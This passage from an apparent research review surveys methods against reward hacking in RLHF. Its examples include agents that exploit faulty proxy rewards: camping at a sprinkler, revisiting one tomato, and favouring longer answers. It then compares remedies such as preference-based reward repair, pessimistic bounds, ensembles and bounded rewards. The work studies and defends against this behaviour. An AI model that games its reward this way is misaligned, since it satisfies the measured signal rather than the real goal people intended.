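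### Comparing optimised with ordinary behaviour

A policy's own responses may also be too similar to reveal what is wrong with them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes an agent that has to water tomatoes on a grid. The true reward counts each tomato once. The proxy also rewards the agent for standing at a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes look watered, so an agent that optimises the proxy goes to the sprinkler and stays there.

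They tested an existing method that learns a correction to the proxy from pairs of the agent's own trajectories. Since the agent was heading for the sprinkler, its better trajectories were those that passed more tomatoes on the way, so the correction raised the reward along that route. The agent kept to the same part of the grid and never learned about the tomatoes in the other half. More comparisons of the same kind did not help.

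Their own method, *preference-based reward repair* (PBRR), pairs each optimised trajectory with one from a reference policy. The repaired reward is r_proxy + g, where g is a correction learned by a neural network. If the proxy ranks a pair correctly, the training loss keeps g close to zero for both trajectories. If it ranks the pair wrongly, the loss keeps g close to zero for the better trajectory, so the correction mostly lowers the score of the worse one. These restrictions weaken as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows, which allows other corrections if they are needed to fit the data.

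The tests of PBRR covered the tomato grid, motorway traffic, insulin doses and pandemic rules. Each round used 361 comparisons in the first two tasks, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic. After two rounds, PBRR achieved a substantially higher true reward than every competing method in all the tasks except traffic, where it matched a method that learned a reward from scratch. Its policies eventually outperformed the reference policy in all four tasks. PBRR matched or outperformed the other methods even when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network.

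The faults that PBRR repaired came from proxies that people wrote by hand, not from a narrow range of feedback. One proxy left out the political consequences of lockdowns. Another rewarded average speed, which led automated cars to block a slip road so that traffic already on the motorway could go faster. The simulated labels came from the true reward. Correct comparisons that include the harmful behaviour should help with almost any faulty proxy, so PBRR's success is little evidence of why a proxy is faulty. It does show that the choice of pairs matters, because other methods with the same number of comparisons did worse.

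#### A learned reward with missing combinations

The same study contains an example closer to range failure. One of the competing methods learned a reward for the tomato grid from scratch. After 1,800 comparisons, its training data included many pairs in which the trajectory that visited more tomatoes was preferred. It learned to reward every entry into a square with a tomato, whereas the true reward counts only the first visit. The resulting policy stayed at a single tomato and collected the learned reward repeatedly.

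The data had apparently not separated the number of visits from the number of different tomatoes, much as the earlier data did not separate words from sources. Optimisation then produced a policy that visited one tomato many times. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe the error as confusing a means with an end, which is compatible with this reading. As more comparisons arrived, the policy's performance repeatedly fell and recovered. The researchers attribute these swings to small changes in the reward that produce large changes in the policy, though they could also occur if each round closed one gap and optimisation then exploited another.

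Repairs can also be incomplete. When policies were trained for longer against the rewards that PBRR had repaired, performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but eventually deteriorated in the insulin task. The repaired insulin reward was good enough for the amount of optimisation used while collecting comparisons, but not for the longer training.

### Pairs that separate length from content

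If the reward model has confused length with content inside the range, comparisons from that range should be enough to correct it. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, built such comparisons from a public collection of about 699,000 comparisons. They sorted the responses into five groups by length, sampled 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was longer, and used GPT-4o-mini to edit them. Some edits changed a response's length to match the other response in the pair while keeping its meaning. Others kept the length but changed the content, for example by removing details.

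A reward model may score a 300-word answer above a 150-word one, but reverse the order once the longer answer is cut to 150 words with the same content. The researchers take such a reversal as a sign that the original preference came from length. In 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47 per cent), more than half of the length edits reversed the order. For these pairs, the new training data include the two versions of equal length, with the originally shorter answer labelled as the winner. The label comes from the reward model's changed scores, and no person checks it. Together with the pairs that differ in content, the new data contain 412,286 training pairs.

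The researchers then tested reward models on human judgements in which people had preferred a clearly shorter answer. The original model agreed with people on 24.9 per cent of these pairs, and the fully retrained model on 49.3 per cent. Retraining removed most of the preference for length, but the model still did no better than guessing. Its average accuracy on the first version of RewardBench was 51 per cent, also close to guessing.

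Policies trained on the reward models differed more clearly. A language-model judge compared their answers with those of another model. After a statistical adjustment to remove the judge's preference for longer answers, the policy trained on the original reward model won 19.0 per cent of comparisons, and the policy trained on the corrected one won 37.2 per cent. Without the adjustment, they won 28.5 and 32.6 per cent. The corrected policy's answers were on average 45 per cent shorter.

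This is good evidence for a misleading correlation, but no evidence for a missing range. The length groups come from the existing data, and Kim and colleagues discarded the pairs with the most extreme differences in length. Reinforcement learning with the original reward model also did not make answers longer (their average length was 2,061 before and 2,048 afterwards), so there is no sign that it pushed the policy towards untested lengths.

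The new pairs add coverage by supplying combinations that ordinary data lack, such as the content of a long answer in a short one. But if the original answers all have 300 words or fewer, the pairs provide no information about 2,000-word answers. They also do not address other features. Kim and colleagues did not measure whether their correction made the policy more overconfident, as the earlier length penalty did.

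### Pessimism and the form of the reward model

The remedies so far try to correct the reward. *Pessimism* instead lowers the proxy reward wherever the data leave it uncertain, so that the policy has less reason to go there. A common version replaces the estimated reward r̂(y) with a lower confidence bound:

r_low(y) = r̂(y) − k · s(y).

Here s(y) is the uncertainty of the estimate, and k determines how much of it to subtract. Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so s(y) must measure uncertainty relative to a baseline response.

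Whether this helps depends on what s(y) includes, as the eleven-response example shows. After 100 comparisons between responses with a from 0 to 4, the linear model has a slope of 0.49 with a standard error of about 0.11. With a = 0 as the baseline and k = 2, the lower bound therefore still rises by 0.27 per unit of a, and a = 10 still scores highest. After 1,000 comparisons, the lower bound rises by about 0.42 per unit. More data make the pessimistic reward worse because the standard error includes uncertainty about the slope but not about whether reward is linear in a.

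The quadratic model benefits much more. After 100 narrow comparisons, the standard error of its predicted reward is about 0.5 at a = 4 but 5.2 at a = 10. Subtracting two standard errors reduces the share of datasets in which a = 10 scores highest from 14 per cent to less than 1 per cent. A lower bound can reflect the uncertainty in an untested region only if the model allows for the ways reward might change there.

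#### Ensembles

With large networks, developers often estimate uncertainty by training several reward models and measuring how much they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that three common ways of combining such an *ensemble* are versions of one formula:

r_low = −β ln E[e^(−r/β)],

where E is the average over the ensemble. As β grows, the result approaches the members' mean score. As β approaches zero, it approaches the lowest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

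Suppose eight of ten reward models extend the straight line and give a 2,000-word answer 10 points, while the other two give it −7, its true value under peaked utility. All ten give a 300-word answer 1.5 points. The long answer's mean score is 6.6, so averaging would still favour it. The formula with β at 2 gives it −3.8, which would favour the short answer. With β at 0.1, the formula gives −6.8, but the bell-curve version gives about −250, far below any model's score. Hahami and colleagues warn about this excessive penalty and note that variance is hard to estimate from a few models. With five, the typical error in the variance is about 71 per cent of the variance itself.

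Disagreement within an ensemble reveals missing coverage only when the members fill the gap differently. If all ten models extend the straight line, they agree on 10 points, the variance is zero, and every version of the formula returns 10. This is a real risk because the members usually learn from the same comparisons and often share an architecture or a pretrained base. Hahami and colleagues cite work by Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but that their members can fail in the same way. When an ensemble fails to prevent hacking, its members may therefore lack the same comparisons, or they may have learned the same mistake from biased raters.

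### Penalising unusual responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate uncertainty without an ensemble. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of a response, using responses that the language model typically writes. Prediction errors should be small for familiar responses and large for strange ones. Their method, called *caution*, subtracts a multiple of the squared error from the reward:

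r_low(y) = r̂(y) − λ · ‖P(y) − T(y)‖²,

where T is the reward model's representation and P the small network's prediction. Best-of-n then picks the response with the highest lowered reward.

They used a 3-billion-parameter language model and counted correct answers, so they did not need a gold model. The small network learned only from responses to school mathematics problems in a dataset called GSM8K. With the reward model alone, accuracy on new GSM8K problems peaked at 79.3 per cent and then fell as n grew. At n = 512, the percentages of correct answers were:

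| Test | Reward alone | Penalty alone | Reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (other reasoning tasks) | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

The GSM8K results are what one would expect if unusual responses caused the decline. The reward model adds a little useful information, and the penalty removes its worst choices. On the other tests, the penalty worked better without the reward model, so the reward model was a poor guide there even when the penalty discouraged unusual responses. Yu and colleagues suggest that it relies on misleading correlations when problems are much harder than those it was trained on.

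The penalty may also improve accuracy for a reason unrelated to uncertainty. In one example, the reward model gave a very high score to a long, incorrect answer that ignored the required format, and the penalty moved it to near the bottom of 1,000 candidates. Typical answers follow the format. If they are also more often correct, choosing the most typical one would raise accuracy regardless of what the reward model had learned.

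Caution doesn't use the comparisons either. The small network is trained on the language model's ordinary output, which Yu and colleagues use as a stand-in for the reward model's training data. If raters have compared plenty of 2,000-word answers but the language model rarely writes them, caution may penalise them needlessly. Like behaviour-supported policy optimisation, it also misses familiar features that never differ within a pair, such as praise in the essay example.

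The small network also must not be too good at predicting the representations. Larger versions predicted them better, but accuracy was 78 to 80 per cent at n = 512, compared with 81 to 82 per cent for smaller versions. Yu and colleagues explain that a better predictor also reconstructs unusual responses well, so its errors no longer distinguish them from ordinary ones.

### Bounded rewards

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, do not try to identify unfamiliar responses. Their method, *preference as reward* (PAR), limits how much any response can earn. With one reference answer to the same prompt, the new reward is

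r_PAR(y) = σ(r̂(y) − r̂(y_ref)).

This is the Bradley–Terry probability that y beats the reference answer, so it always lies between 0 and 1. Once an answer is almost certain to win, raising its score further barely changes this probability.

In the opening case, suppose the reference answer has 200 words and a score of 1. Under PAR, a 300-word answer then scores 0.62 and a 2,000-word answer 0.9999. This shrinks the long answer's lead from 8.5 points to 0.38 but does not remove it. In the earlier example, where one in 1,000 answers has 2,000 words, optimising the original reward with β at 2 raised that share to 8 per cent. PAR leaves it at about 0.1 per cent at the same β, but raises it to 13 per cent with β at 0.1 and to 96 per cent with β at 0.05.

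PAR never changes which of two answers to a prompt scores higher, so best-of-n would pick the same answer with or without it. During reinforcement learning, it weakens the incentive to reach any very high score, deserved or not. Unlike the reward targets in constrained RLHF, it does not push an excessive reward back down. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues place Fu and colleagues' work among methods that assume the reward already leads to nearly optimal behaviour and needs only calibration. This assumption is false when the highest scores go to the worst answers. A benefit from PAR would also not be evidence that a narrow range of feedback caused the problem, since smaller incentives also limit the damage from biased raters and misleading correlations.

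### What restraint gives up

Limiting a policy to the kinds of responses raters have compared doesn't show whether untested responses are good or bad. A policy that never writes more than 300 words avoids a loss of 8.5 points at 2,000 words if true utility peaks and then falls, but misses a gain of the same size if true utility keeps rising. The developer can't learn which is true unless raters compare longer answers.

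Yu and colleagues make a related criticism of an earlier method that keeps the whole distribution of selected responses close to the original policy. They argue that the method rejects better responses that are only slightly unusual. Their own penalty applies to each response separately, but it also penalizes good responses for being unfamiliar.

Pessimism can also prevent the collection of feedback that would reduce uncertainty. Suppose a carefully sourced answer has won 10 of 14 comparisons with an ordinary one. The estimated difference in reward is ln(10/4), or 0.92, with a standard error of 0.59. Subtracting two standard errors gives −0.27, so a policy that maximises the lower bound writes the ordinary answer. If all new comparisons come from that policy's answers, nobody compares the sourced answer again and its lower bound never rises. At the same win rate, 24 comparisons would have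 made the bound positive, and the policy would have written the sourced answer instead.

Without pessimism, the policy would have written the sourced answer, and raters would soon have confirmed that it was better. It would also have tried 2,000-word answers. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a bad response can do before raters reject it. The harm is low if only raters see the response, but high if the policy is giving insulin to a patient.

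The PBRR experiments directly compare restraining the policy with adding new information. One competing method optimised the original proxy with a penalty for departing from the reference policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose the type and strength of the penalty using the true reward, which no developer would have, but PBRR still performed better. The reference policies were far from optimal, so a policy that stayed close to them could not improve much, while one that moved away could exploit the faulty proxy.

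Developers can combine the two approaches by releasing one set of answers and asking raters to compare another. The public could receive answers from a policy limited to 300 words while raters compare 2,000-word answers from an unrestricted policy. This avoids the trap in the sourced-answer example if the raters read the long answers carefully enough to judge them.
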